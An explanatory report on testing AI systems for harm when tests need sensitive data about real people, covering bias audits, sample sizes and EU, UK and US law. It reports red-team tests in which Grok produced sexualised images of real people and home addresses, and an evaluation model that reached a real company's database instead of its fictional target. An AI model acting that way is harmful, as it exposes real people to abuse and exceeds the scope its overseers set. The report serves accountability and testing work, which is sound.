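# Testing AI systems for harm when the test needs sensitive data about real people

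## Why some safety tests need sensitive data

Companies, regulators, journalists and academic researchers test AI systems to find out what harm they might do. Most of these tests don't involve anyone's private life. For example, a tester can check whether a chatbot will explain how to build a weapon without knowing anything about a real person. But some harms fall on particular people because of their race, their health, their looks or something they typed in confidence. Testing for those harms often requires sensitive data, which is information that could seriously harm a person if it were exposed or misused, such as their race, health, sexuality, intimate images or private conversations.

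LinkedIn uses AI to recommend jobs, rank content and help recruiters search for candidates, and it has promised to check that these systems treat its members fairly. Checking whether a ranking places Black members lower than it should requires comparing them with other members, but LinkedIn mostly does not know which of its members are Black. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026), a paper by LinkedIn staff, reports that about 6% of the site's US members have given their race or ethnicity in a voluntary survey. That is too few for general use, and the people who answer such a survey differ from those who ignore it.

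LinkedIn could press every member to answer, or guess each member's race and keep the guesses on file. Osoba and colleagues list what might follow. Someone could pick individuals out of supposedly aggregate results. A later team could turn a file built for fairness to discriminatory ends, and members who learned of the file might stop trusting the company. The damage would fall hardest on the people whom the measurement is there to protect, and it would grow with the size of the file and the time LinkedIn kept it. But if LinkedIn measures nothing, any bias in the ranking stays where it is and nobody can see it. (The company's eventual answer was to compute group averages from encrypted estimates of race, which it deletes after each run.)

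Many organisations do not test for some kinds of bias because they lack the demographic data. For *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (2021), Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues interviewed 38 people who worked on or near algorithmic fairness at 26 organisations, most of them technology companies. Almost all described access to demographic data as a significant barrier. Their companies usually had members' gender and age and often tested for bias on those. Outside employment, healthcare and some financial services, few could get data on race, so most did not test for racial bias. One product manager at a social media company said that colleagues ask "Where's race?" after every assessment. The interviews are several years old, and the researchers found some interviewees through their own contacts, so the proportions may not hold for the whole industry.

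### Label, input, answer key, output

In the LinkedIn case, race is a *label*. The auditor needs it to sort the ranking system's results into groups and compare them, but the system itself does not need it. This comparison is a bias audit, a test of how an AI system treats, or performs for, different groups of people. Software does not remove the need for demographic data, which is required by all six of the well-known fairness toolkits that Andrus and colleagues name, including ones from Microsoft, IBM and Google. Labels can be rough, though, because an audit reports on groups. An auditor can sometimes use the probability that a member belongs to a group instead of assigning each person to one.

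Sensitive data can also be the *input* that a tester gives the system. In January 2026, nine Reuters reporters tested whether Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, would still sexualise photographs of real people after Musk's social network X had announced new limits. Reuters' *Exclusive-Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) reports that it sometimes did, and The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* describes the method. The reporters, six men and three women, uploaded fully clothed photographs of themselves and one another, made up stories about who the pictures showed, and told Grok that these people had not consented.

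Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of the first 55 prompts. In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had warned it that the person was particularly vulnerable. About two weeks later, it produced 29 such images from a second batch of 43 prompts. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same or nearly the same requests. A clothed snapshot of a colleague counts as sensitive here, even though it isn't secret, because an AI system can turn it into a sexualised image.

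Other inputs are sensitive from the start, such as a medical note that a hospital's AI system has to summarise or a chatbot conversation that the user took to be private. Business Insider spoke to four contract workers who reviewed conversations with Meta's AI to help train it. According to Fortune (2025), they came across phone numbers and email addresses, and some users had sent selfies and explicit photographs as if to a friend or a lover. A tester who replays real conversations to see how a new model responds handles the same kind of material.

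Privacy tests need an *answer key*, a set of true facts to check the model's output against. In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent the names and affiliations of 30 consenting computer scientists and had it search the public web for everything it could find about each of them. People then checked every fact by hand. The agent returned about 101 facts per person with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, 79% of them correct, and 96 with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 93% of them correct. A raw count would have ranked GPT-4.1 first, even though Gemini found more correct facts. But the check also left the researchers with 30 verified profiles, which would be more useful to a stalker than the agent's raw output.

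Everything in those profiles came from public sources, but Chen and colleagues give an example of how combining public information can still expose someone. An anonymous user posts a conference's acceptance email with the personal details masked, and mentions that it is a first paper. Another post praises the food near campus, and the site displays the user's city. The city has one university and the conference publishes its list of accepted papers, so an agent that combines these details can name the user. The researchers surveyed 60 people, who rated profiles assembled this way as more invasive than facts inferred from a single source. Testers therefore cannot assume that public data are not sensitive.

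Finally, the sensitive data may be the test's *output*, even when the tester has collected none. In December 2025 the technology site Futurism published Harrison Dupré's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People*, which tested whether Grok would reveal where people live. Some prompts were just a name and the word "address". The test used the names of 33 people who were not public figures. Grok returned a correct, current home address for ten of them, an old address for seven more and a correct workplace for four. Sherman's *Dear Chatbots* (2026) cites these findings and asks chatbot companies to stop helping people track others down.

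Futurism had not asked for phone numbers, email addresses or the names and addresses of relatives, but Grok often added them. In a dozen cases it returned details of somebody other than the person named, often as a list of people with similar names and their supposed addresses. These results matter for anyone planning a similar test. Futurism could not have asked those strangers for consent, because nobody knew beforehand who they would be.

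Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system behave harmfully in order to find its weaknesses. A tester who gets a system to produce an intimate image of a real person then possesses that image. Possessing child sexual abuse material can itself be a crime, so the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026) left that category out when it ran 420 attacks on four chatbots, and tested only the other six kinds of harm on its list. Tests with fictional targets can also expose real data. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a model that was supposed to attack an invented company but instead reached a real company's database, with several hundred rows of production data.

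The main kinds of test map onto the four roles roughly like this:

| Kind of test | Role of the sensitive data |
|---|---|
| Bias audit | Label; often input too, such as the photographs or records that the system scores |
| Test of an image model for sexual or abusive images | Output; input as well if the tester uploads a real person's photograph |
| Test of a chatbot's safety for children | Mostly output, since the tester can invent the child |
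| Test of an age check | Input (a face) and answer key (the person's true age) |
| Test for leaking or inferring personal facts | Answer key and output |
| Test for deception or manipulation | Input, when the tester uses real people's conversations |

### Synthetic data and validity

One way to avoid using sensitive data is to use synthetic data, meaning invented records, texts or images made to resemble real ones. LinkedIn's staff did this to check the accuracy of their encrypted calculation. They generated 40,000 imaginary queries, gave the imaginary members random race probabilities, and planted known gaps between neighbouring places in the ranking. The calculation recovered those gaps to within 0.0003. This was a good test of the arithmetic, but it could not show whether real Black members rank too low, because the only gaps in the data were the ones the staff had planted.

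So the same invented data can be excellent evidence for one conclusion and worthless for another. This is a matter of validity, the degree to which a test result supports the conclusion someone draws from it about real use.

Real data do not guarantee a valid test. Chen and colleagues chose academics because they leave a long, orderly public record, which made the study a worst case by design. Accuracy would probably be below the study's 93% for a plumber with a common name and no web page. The Reuters reporters did not ask Grok for full nudity or explicit sex acts, which might have brought the images under US laws against intimate-image abuse, so their figures do not show whether Grok would have produced either. They also could not tell whether the lower rate in their second batch was due to a change at the company or to chance.

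Privacy protection can weaken a result. LinkedIn leaves residents of certain US states out of its race measurements because of local privacy laws. Osoba and colleagues report low bias in two ranking systems, but the finding covers only the remaining members, and they say it may not generalise to the others.

### Whose interests are at stake

The decision to run one of these tests affects the people in the data, the people an untested system would harm, and the testers. A choice that benefits one group may seriously harm another.

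Data subjects, the people the data are about, have an interest in the tester holding as little data as possible for as short a time as possible. They may also not want to take part. Andrus and colleagues interviewed someone who worked on making search results more diverse at a social media company. That person's team surveyed users on whether they would give more demographic information to help, and the consensus was no. Users suspected that the company would use their answers to decide what not to show them.

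The people whom an untested system would harm are harder to consult, because nobody knows who they are until the harm happens. Bloomberg Government's *Grok's Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026) reports, citing industry watchdogs, that in January 2026, at the peak of the abuse that led to X's new limits, users were having Grok undress people in images thousands of times an hour. The victims, who included a deputy prime minister, had an obvious interest in someone testing the system hard with realistic photographs before its release, but they had no way to ask for that. One manager told Andrus and colleagues how company lawyers weigh the benefit of a bias test against the risk that the data will leak or turn up in a lawsuit, and the people whom the untested product will hurt have no part in that decision.

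Sometimes the people whose data a test needs are also the people it could protect. A Black LinkedIn member, for example, could be harmed both by a file of members' races and by a biased ranking that nobody has measured. The Reuters reporters tested with photographs of themselves, which avoided using outsiders' data but limited the test to nine journalists.

Testers have to look at the model's output, which can harm them. Pendse and colleagues argue that red-teaming shares many of the psychological risks of reviewing bad content and adds some of its own, because red-teamers help to create the material. For example, they may have to adopt the outlook and coded language of white supremacists to see whether a model will write racist material. Red-teamers have reported nightmares, intrusive thoughts and lasting guilt. Knowing that they are talking to a machine may not protect them much. In a virtual-reality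 version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, people who gave electric shocks to a simulated learner showed physical signs of stress although they knew she was not real. The stress was weaker but still present when she existed only as text. It is unclear how common such harm is among red-teamers, since Pendse and colleagues rely on interviews, press accounts and comparisons with other jobs, and the red-teamers in a study at Anthropic felt positive about their tasks.

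A test can put testers at risk even when it contains no real person's data. Hundreds of contractors on a Meta project posed as teenagers to see how ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI handled dangerous subjects, according to The Next Web's *Meta paid contractors to pose as teens and probe rival AI chatbots*, which draws on an investigation by WIRED magazine. The teenagers were fictitious, with invented birth dates and throwaway email accounts. One round included more than 45,000 prompts, and a spreadsheet of 3,748 prompts included hundreds about suicide and self-harm and at least 239 about sex or romance. A former contractor said that colleagues feared they might be generating or preserving abuse material. Two lawyers who reviewed examples for WIRED after the work was done thought they did not amount to soliciting such material.

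## Deciding whether the test needs real people's data

Whether a test needs real people's data depends on what its result has to show. A tester can usually work this out on paper, before asking anyone for records:

1. Write down the claim that the result is to support, and the result that would count against it.
2. Name the smallest piece of data that could prove the claim wrong.
3. Ask whether existing totals, volunteers, invented records or an inspection of the model would supply it.
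4. Only if none of them would, ask for identifiable records, and then only for the people and details that the planned analysis uses.

### How the answer changes with the claim

*Navigating Demographic Measurement for Fairness and Equity* (Bogen, 2024), a guide from the US digital-rights nonprofit Center for Democracy and Technology, advises testers to decide first whether they are measuring harm to real people or bias in how a system handles representations of people, such as names and pictures.

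Testers don't need real people's data to check a claim that a CV-screening model treats two names differently. They can send the model the same invented CV under each name, and repeat this with enough CVs to rule out chance. If the scores match, the claim is wrong.

Now suppose an employer wants to know whether its system rejects applicants from one ethnic group more often than others. Invented CVs cannot answer this. Real applicants also differ in their schools, addresses and work histories, and a tester who invents CVs has to decide all of those. A model could ignore names completely and still reject more people from one group because it marks down gaps in employment. So the employer needs the outcomes of real applicants, sorted by group. (These would not show that names made the difference, so neither test can replace the other.)

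| Claim | Smallest data that could refute it | Real people's records? |
|---|---|---|
| The model scores two names differently | Pairs of invented CVs that differ only in the name | No |
| Image searches for "CEO" return mostly men | The images, labelled by apparent gender | No records of users |
| The platform gives less reach to posts from some areas | Total views by postcode | Totals are enough |
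| Our system rejects applicants from this group more often | Numbers of applicants and rejections in each group | Yes, though someone else may be able to supply the totals |
| The system rejected this applicant because of an error in her file | Her file | Yes |

The postcode claim is a useful compromise. Bogen notes that US postcodes correlate with race closely enough for a gap between areas to suggest racial bias, but the result still only describes areas. A tester should not use postcodes to assign a race to each user.

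The written claim should include the size of gap that would cause concern. Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, recommends setting this threshold before a specific test, because testers who choose it afterwards can too easily explain away a bad result. There is no standard figure. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) argues that assessors must justify the evidence they require by how severe an error would be, who would be harmed by it, whether it is reversible, and what alternatives are feasible.

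### What might do instead

In the Netherlands, group totals were enough to confirm discrimination on a national scale. From 2012 to 2023 the student-finance agency, DUO, used students' type of education, age and distance from their parents' home to score their risk of improperly claiming a grant. Journalists and the accountancy firm PwC, who had to rely on surnames and assessments, found that DUO's investigators targeted students with a migration background, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024). The national statistics office then gave the nonprofit Algorithm Audit group totals on students' origins, which showed that inspectors visited students of non-European descent more often even when the risk of fraud was low.

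The auditors did not need to know where any individual student came from. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm Using an Unsupervised Bias Detection Tool*, also asked what they could have found with no demographic data at all. They used software to sort 298,882 students into clusters and find the one that DUO flagged as high-risk most disproportionately. Its members were more often in vocational education, lived close to their parents, and were relatively often aged 15–18 or 25–50. This matched the groups that the official totals had shown to be worse off. Without those totals, the cluster would have revealed little beyond DUO's own scoring rules. The statistics office supplied the link to migration, but few countries' statistics offices could do the same for sexuality, for example.

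Volunteers are the next option, but they are rarely typical. Bogen (2024) notes that some communities decline or misreport at especially high rates. The people who answered LinkedIn's survey were not typical, and LinkedIn tried to correct for this statistically. Osoba and colleagues report that the corrected estimates pointed in the right direction but their size was hard to pin down, and each AI system would have needed its own correction. On that evidence, data from volunteers might support the claim that a ranking disadvantages a group, but not a claim about how much.

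Invented records are the right choice for testing claims about names, words and pictures, but they can contain only what their inventors think to include. EU law makes comparing real data with the alternatives part of its test of strict necessity. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 4a*, an organisation may use the most protected kinds of personal data to find and correct bias only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough.

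In one experiment, looking inside the model improved a tester's estimates less than running more queries did. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained 1,650 small classifiers on invented data, each with a known gap between its average predictions for two groups. They then trained a second network, a probe, to estimate the gap from between 4 and 100 queries. With a reasonably large probe, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while access to the classifier's internal layers cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the outputs, and more cases give a better estimate of an average.

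Inspection was much more useful for detecting lies by large language models. Goyal and colleagues scored their probes on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The probes averaged 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no access to the models' internal layers, and 0.92 with 100 transcripts and access to one internal layer. If that held for real conversations, a tester with access could read far fewer of them. But the best-equipped probes' average fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lie missing from their training, so the few transcripts would have to include lies like the ones the tester is worried about.

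Even when a test needs real records, it may not need everyone's group label. In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, Tomar (2025) ran audits on US census survey data, each recommending a way to make a model fairer. Hiding labels from the methods being compared changed the recommendation 37% of the time, while rerunning the audit with all the labels and a different random seed and sample changed it 54% of the time. Tomar kept all the labels for measuring the gaps between groups, so the finding supports collecting fewer labels for choosing a remedy, but not for measuring the problem.

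### How many people

Suppose the employer's claim holds up and the test does need real applicants' data. The employer wants to detect a system that selects 50% of one group and 45% of another. It will test at the 5% level, meaning a fair system would trigger a false alarm 5% of the time. It also wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size if one exists.

A selection rate *p* measured on *n* people has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. With *n* people in each group, the variance of the difference between the two rates is the sum of both:

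(0.50 × 0.50 + 0.45 × 0.55) / *n* = 0.4975 / *n*

The square root of this is the standard error, the typical amount by which chance moves the measured gap. A test at the 5% level reports a disparity when the measured gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For the measured gap to clear that bar 80% of the time, the true gap has to sit another 0.84 standard errors above it, so 2.80 in total. Setting 0.05 equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for *n* gives:

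*n* = 2.80² × 0.4975 / 0.05² ≈ 1,560 people per group

If the smaller group makes up 2% of users, finding 1,560 of its members by random sampling takes 1,560 / 0.02 = 78,000 people on average. About half of samples that size would fall slightly short. Drawing about 81,000 people gives a 95% chance of finding enough.

The figure of 78,000 assumes that the employer compares two groups of equal size and ignores most of the majority members it has drawn. If it uses all of them, it has 49 majority members for each minority member, so its estimate of the majority's rate is almost exact and adds very little to the standard error. About 790 minority members are then enough, which takes roughly 40,000 draws.

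The size of the gap matters more than anything else in the formula because it is squared. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of people needed. *Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis* (2026) shows that power and the confidence level enter only as a constant multiplier. Raising the power from 80% to 90%, for example, increases the number of people needed by about a third, whatever the selection rates are.

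This is why the tester should first decide how large a gap matters. US enforcement agencies use a rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, that treats a selection rate below 80% of the best-treated group's as evidence of adverse impact. Rates of 50% and 45% pass, since the lower rate is 90% of the higher. An employer that only needs to detect a gap as large as 50% against 40% needs about 385 people per group, a quarter of the number needed to detect 50% against 45%.

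Some claims take far more people to test. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) point out in *KAISEN* that a test of how often a medical model misses sick patients can only use patients who are sick. Suppose the rates of 50% and 45% were detection rates for a disease that affects one person in ten. Getting 1,560 sick patients per group would then require 15,600 members of each group. If a group makes up 2% of patients, finding that many members would require drawing 780,000 patients.

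### The small-group problem

Even if the employer in the example uses everyone it samples, it has to learn the ethnicity of about 40,000 people to find 790 members of one group. Most of the other 39,000 disclose their ethnicity mainly so that the employer can find those 790. If the group made up half of all users, about 3,100 people would be enough in total. The employer could avoid these extra disclosures by sampling from a list of the minority's members, but those members have more reason to fear such a list than any other file.

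If a group is too small, no test result can show discrimination against it. In hiring, it is normal to reject about 90% of applicants. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* that at a 90% rejection rate, a group needs at least 35 members, all of them rejected, for the result to be statistically significant. This is roughly because a fair system would reject 34 people in a row 2.8% of the time, and a two-sided test at the 5% level allows only 2.5% in each direction.

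People in the smallest groups are also the easiest to re-identify. If an audit reports that the system rejected all three Native American women who applied in March, anyone who knows that one of them applied that month learns that she was rejected. Leaving out that line may not help, because a reader can sometimes recover it by subtracting the published groups from the total. LinkedIn guards against such subtraction by setting minimum group sizes and banning some measurements, according to Osoba and colleagues. Each added characteristic makes the problem worse, since dividing people by race, sex and age at once leaves fewer in each group.

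So auditors leave small groups out. Tomar excluded any group with fewer than 25 people in the test data. New York City requires annual bias audits of automated hiring tools but lets auditors drop any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, as long as they justify it. Bogen (2024) warns that this threshold may well exclude Native and Indigenous people and many combinations of race and sex. A percentage is also a strange cutoff, because 2% of a million applicants is 20,000 people, far more than the calculation above requires, while 2% of a thousand is 20 people, too few for almost any analysis.

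Merging small categories gives larger samples but can hide a badly treated group behind a well-treated one. Pooling data from several organisations also gives larger samples, and it keeps the groups separate. *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (2025) suggests pooling for education research, where test sets rarely exceed 2,000 students. A group that makes up 2% of such a set has 40 members, and by the formula above, a test would reliably detect only a gap of about 20 percentage points or more. However, pooling gives more people access to a larger number of sensitive records.

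### Collecting too much, and concluding too much

A common mistake is to collect data that no planned analysis uses. Drawing an empty results table with labelled rows and columns before collecting anything helps to catch this. Any detail on the collection form that would not help to fill a cell should be left out. Other signs of this mistake are a field justified as possibly useful later, or a form that offers twelve ethnic categories when the analysis will merge them into four. Asking members of a tiny group for their ethnicity and then dropping the group from the results puts their privacy at risk without adding to the findings.

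Testers cannot plan an analysis for a harm they haven't thought of, and Bogen (2025) warns against testing for specific harms at the expense of open-ended exploration. Exploration can usually begin with interviews, invented users and the testers' own accounts. Once it turns up a suspected harm, testers can write down a claim about that harm.

The opposite mistake is to report "no disparity found" from a sample too small to detect one. If the true rates are 50% and 45% and the auditor has 200 people in each group, the test will detect the gap only about 17% of the time. Roy and colleagues note that a clean result can mean there is no disparity, the group was too small, or the auditor looked at the wrong features, and that the printed output looks the same in each case. In their simulations, a tool for diagnosing the cause of a disparity got all 144 cases right under controlled conditions.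 When they ran it on the wrong columns of data, it missed all 48 cases it should have caught and gave no warning.

A finding of "no disparity" may mean little if the report leaves out the group sizes, the margins of error, and the smallest gap the test could have detected. If the auditor with 200 people per group measures rates of 50% and 47%, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 7 points in the second group's favour to 13 points against it. Reporting that range lets readers see that the test hasn't settled whether there is a disparity.

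A large number of unlabelled people is another warning sign. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) collected 116 bias audits published under New York's law. Most reported results that met the four-fifths rule, but the paper shows that many of the tools could be breaking it once applicants with missing demographic data are counted. It illustrates the rule with a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.8, which just passes. If another 20 rejected applicants had left the question about sex blank and all of them were women, the ratio would be 0.67.

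## What data protection and discrimination law allow

Discrimination law holds employers and lenders responsible for biased decisions, but it rarely gives them a right to collect the data that would reveal the bias, such as applicants' ethnicity, and privacy law often forbids it. The EU bans organisations from using the most sensitive data by default, but in 2026 it widened an exception for bias testing. The UK has had an exception for equality monitoring since 2018. The United States has no general ban, so the rules depend on the sector and the state. New York City makes employers publish audits that break down results by race, while federal rules stop lenders from asking about race for most loans other than mortgages.

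### Why bias testing fitted Article 9 poorly

Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, forbids organisations from processing special category data unless an exception applies. These are data about race or ethnicity, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade-union membership, health, sex life and sexual orientation, along with genetic data and biometric data used to identify someone. "Processing" covers almost anything an organisation can do with data, including collecting it or guessing someone's ethnicity from their surname. Sex and age are not special category data, so an employer in Paris can check its hiring tool for sex bias under the GDPR's ordinary rules, but it needs an exception to check for racial bias.

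*Using sensitive data to prevent discrimination by artificial intelligence* (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2023) divides the exceptions into two types, consent and specific EU or national laws. A hiring company generally cannot rely on consent, as *Co-designing for Compliance* (2026) explains, because consent has to be free and an applicant may suspect that she will lose the job if she refuses. Developers of large systems would have to get clear, informed consent from everyone in the data, which IAPP's *AI development and scientific research* calls impractical, if not impossible, at scale. Even with valid consent, the data would cover only volunteers and would have the distortions that LinkedIn found in its survey.

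The other route needs a legislature to have passed a suitable law. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) concludes that recruiters would rarely meet Article 9's conditions, and that this is a problem when sensitive data is strictly necessary to detect discrimination. Article 9 also exempts data that people have "manifestly made public", but most applicants have not published their ethnicity or religion. So an employer often could not find out that its AI system was wrongly rejecting people of one ethnicity, because it did not know applicants' ethnicity and the GDPR in principle barred it from asking. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2025) explain this problem for Dutch lawyers in *De spanning tussen het non-discriminatierecht en het gegevensbeschermingsrecht*.

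Article 10(5) of the AI Act of 2024 let providers, the organisations that develop AI systems, use special category data to find and correct bias in high-risk systems, such as those for hiring, lending or allocating benefits. This exception did not cover deployers, the organisations that use such systems. Under it, a software company could test its CV-ranking tool for ethnic bias, but an employer that bought the tool could not. The European Parliament's *Algorithmic discrimination under the AI Act and the GDPR* (2025) still treated how the exception fitted with the GDPR as an open question.

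### The conditions in Article 4a

On 27 July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced Article 10(5) with a new Article 4a. An organisation may now use special category data to detect and correct bias if this is strictly necessary and the organisation meets six conditions. Failing any one of them makes the test unlawful.

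The tester must show that the test could not be done effectively with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. An employer comparing rejection rates could explain that invented CVs cannot show what happened to its real applicants. But the employer would probably fail this condition if a statistics office could supply reliable group totals for those applicants. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the old Article 10(5) into a checklist, which includes whether the organisation has a technical or statistical analysis showing that it could not reliably detect the bias without the sensitive data. The conditions carried over almost unchanged, so the checklist is still usable.

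The data must be protected by technical limits on re-use and by state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation, which means replacing names with codes and storing the key separately. A written policy against re-use would not be enough, because if the recruitment software can read the ethnicity column, a later team can use that column for another purpose.

Only authorised people bound by confidentiality may see the data, and the organisation must document who does. One item on the checklist is whether the logs record every access, so that someone could spot unauthorised viewing.

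No other party may receive or access the data, and this condition complicates independent audits more than any other. Article 4a does not define "other parties". Under the GDPR, a contractor that handles data only on an organisation's instructions is not a third party, so hiring an auditor on those terms may be acceptable, but the broad wording makes it risky. A more cautious employer would run the auditor's code on its own computers and share only the totals. The condition also hinders pooling raw records from several organisations, which would otherwise help with small groups.

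The organisation must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or once the retention period ends, whichever comes first. If the test finds no bias, only the retention period limits how long the organisation can keep the data. An organisation that never set one could end up keeping the data indefinitely. The checklist therefore includes a defined retention period, a named person responsible for deletion, and a log of the deletion.

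The organisation's records must explain why it strictly needed the data and why other data would not have served the same purpose. The tester should write this explanation before collecting the data, because one written after a complaint will be less convincing.

A tester that meets all six conditions must still comply with the rest of the GDPR. It needs an ordinary legal basis for using personal data, has to tell people what it is doing, and will normally have to assess the risks in advance if it uses a large file of ethnicity data.

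### Who may rely on Article 4a

| Organisation | May it use Article 4a? | Does it have to test for bias? |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a high-risk system | Yes, under paragraph 1 | Yes, from December 2027 for uses such as hiring, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Deployer of a high-risk system, such as an employer | Yes, under paragraph 2 | Article 4a creates no duty |
| Provider or deployer of any other AI system or model | Yes, under paragraph 2 | Article 4a creates no duty |
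| Journalist, academic or campaign group testing someone else's system | Article 4a does not mention them | No |

Paragraph 2 also requires that the possible bias be likely to affect people's health and safety, harm their fundamental rights, or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. An employer checking for racial bias in hiring would have little trouble meeting this requirement, but a company checking whether its music recommendations vary by religion would struggle to meet it.

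Providers of high-risk systems can already use the permission to prepare for bias checks that become compulsory later. Their permission may be narrower than the deployers', however. It covers the bias checks in Article 10(2), which concern the data used to train and test a system. *Co-designing for Compliance*, written before the amendment, concluded that the old exception did not cover monitoring a system's output after release. Paragraph 1 keeps the link to Article 10(2), so providers' permission may still not cover that monitoring. Paragraph 2 has no such link, so an employer that deploys a system has a stronger legal argument for comparing outcomes among its real applicants.

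Academics and other outsiders have to rely on the GDPR's exception for scientific research and statistics, which depends on a supporting EU or national law. Whether they can use sensitive data can therefore differ between member states.

### The dispute over the wider exception

The argument for the change is that bias can also arise in systems that are not high-risk, and when organisations use a system as well as when developers build it. In the regulation's preamble, the lawmakers give the example of risk-scoring tools for public permits and licences, which could shut some groups out of public services. The Dutch student-finance case showed that checking that a system ignores ethnicity is not enough. In *Sensitive data, AI discrimination and the GDPR*, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2025) suggest testing whether combinations of the facts the agency used predict a student's ethnicity,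 which requires knowing the ethnicity of some students.

The EU's board of national data protection authorities (EDPB) and the supervisor of the EU's own institutions (EDPS) supported the extension in principle in *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026). They accepted that undetected bias may put more people at risk than the test does, and that no list of high-risk systems can be complete. But they wanted tighter wording than the European Commission's November 2025 draft, which had dropped the word "strictly" and asked only that the processing be "necessary" or "necessary and proportionate". They asked for strict necessity throughout, specific examples, and a limit to cases where the risk from bias was serious enough to justify using such data.

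They got most of what they asked for. "Strictly necessary" is back in both paragraphs, the permit example is in the preamble, and paragraph 2 lists the harms that count. The final text has no separate test of how serious the risk must be, so a tester has to judge whether bias is "likely" to harm fundamental rights without being told how much harm is enough.

Europe's networks of equality bodies and human rights institutions, Equinet and ENNHRI, took a similar view. Their joint statement of March 2026 accompanies College voor de Rechten van de Mens' *Inbreng College op mondeling overleg Omnibus Digitaal en Omnibus AI* (2026), a submission by the Dutch human rights institute to the Senate. The networks "generally endorse" the wider permission but distinguish collecting sensitive data to audit a system from collecting it while building one, a distinction Article 4a does not draw. Both can be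 legitimate, they argue, but unless the law ties collection to concrete anti-discrimination duties, the law could make large files of sensitive data normal without making bias easier to find.

Other groups objected more strongly. ECNL's *AI Omnibus* argues that the extension defies the principles of data minimisation, necessity and proportionality, and AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* calls it worrying. The fullest objection comes from the European Disability Forum (EDF), whose *A briefing explaining the AI omnibus deal* argues that organisations can use people's data without their consent, and in practice will often decide for themselves whether they need it and whether they have kept to the limits. EDF is particularly concerned about recordings of sign language and atypical speech, which are personal and commercially valuable. It fears that companies will take these from disabled people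 in the name of fairness and keep the profits.

EDF is right that Article 4a does not require consent or advance approval. A regulator can inspect the records the article requires, but only after the organisation has used the data. If the organisation relies on its legitimate interests as the ordinary legal basis, people can still object under the GDPR, and it must stop unless it can show compelling grounds to continue. EDF also reports that more than 80 children's rights, family and mental health organisations and experts asked lawmakers to exclude children's data altogether, but the final text has no such exclusion.

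The wording of Article 4a protects against commercial use of the recordings more than EDF suggests. The article covers detecting and correcting bias, so a company that used the recordings to build a new sign-language product would be outside it. There is no enforcement record yet to show whether anyone would notice.

### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR's ban when it left the EU, but its Data Protection Act 2018 contains an exception that suits bias audits much better. Organisations may use data on race or ethnicity, religion or belief, health and sexual orientation where they need it to check whether different groups receive equal opportunity or treatment, with the aim of promoting or maintaining that equality. The exception applies whether or not the system is high-risk. Testers do not separately have to show that synthetic data would fail, although one who could do the test without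 the sensitive data would struggle to show that using it was necessary.

An organisation relying on the exception cannot use the data to make decisions about particular people, so a recruiter may compare rejection rates by ethnicity but may not consult an applicant's ethnicity when deciding whether to interview her. The exception does not apply if the processing is likely to cause someone substantial damage or distress. Anyone can opt out in writing, and the organisation must then stop using that person's data within a reasonable time. The organisation also needs a short policy document explaining how it complies and how long it keeps the data. The exception does not cover political opinions or trade-union membership, so an audit for bias against union members would need another exception.

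The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), treats a deliberate guess at someone's ethnicity as special category data, however unsure the guess. In November 2024 it reported on audits of companies that make AI recruitment tools. Some tools had inferred applicants' gender and ethnicity from their names instead of asking. The ICO found that these guesses were too inaccurate to monitor bias effectively, and that companies often made them without a lawful basis or the applicants' knowledge. A UK employer should therefore start with a voluntary question and use inference only if it can justify doing so.

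### The United States

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to test. An employer or employment agency may not use an automated tool that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The auditor calculates the rate at which the tool selects each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two, then divides it by the rate for the most-selected group. The employer must publish a summary and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The law does not set a pass mark, so an employer can publish a poor ratio and keep using the tool. (Other discrimination law still applies.)

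The audit normally uses data on real candidates. If there are too few for a statistically significant result, the auditor may use other test data if the summary explains its source. City guidance bars auditors from using inferred or imputed race or sex. They must leave people who did not answer out of the ratios and report how many there were. The ban on inference protects candidates from wrong guesses about their race, but it also rules out the most obvious way to deal with missing answers. Those missing answers could change the result of many published audits.

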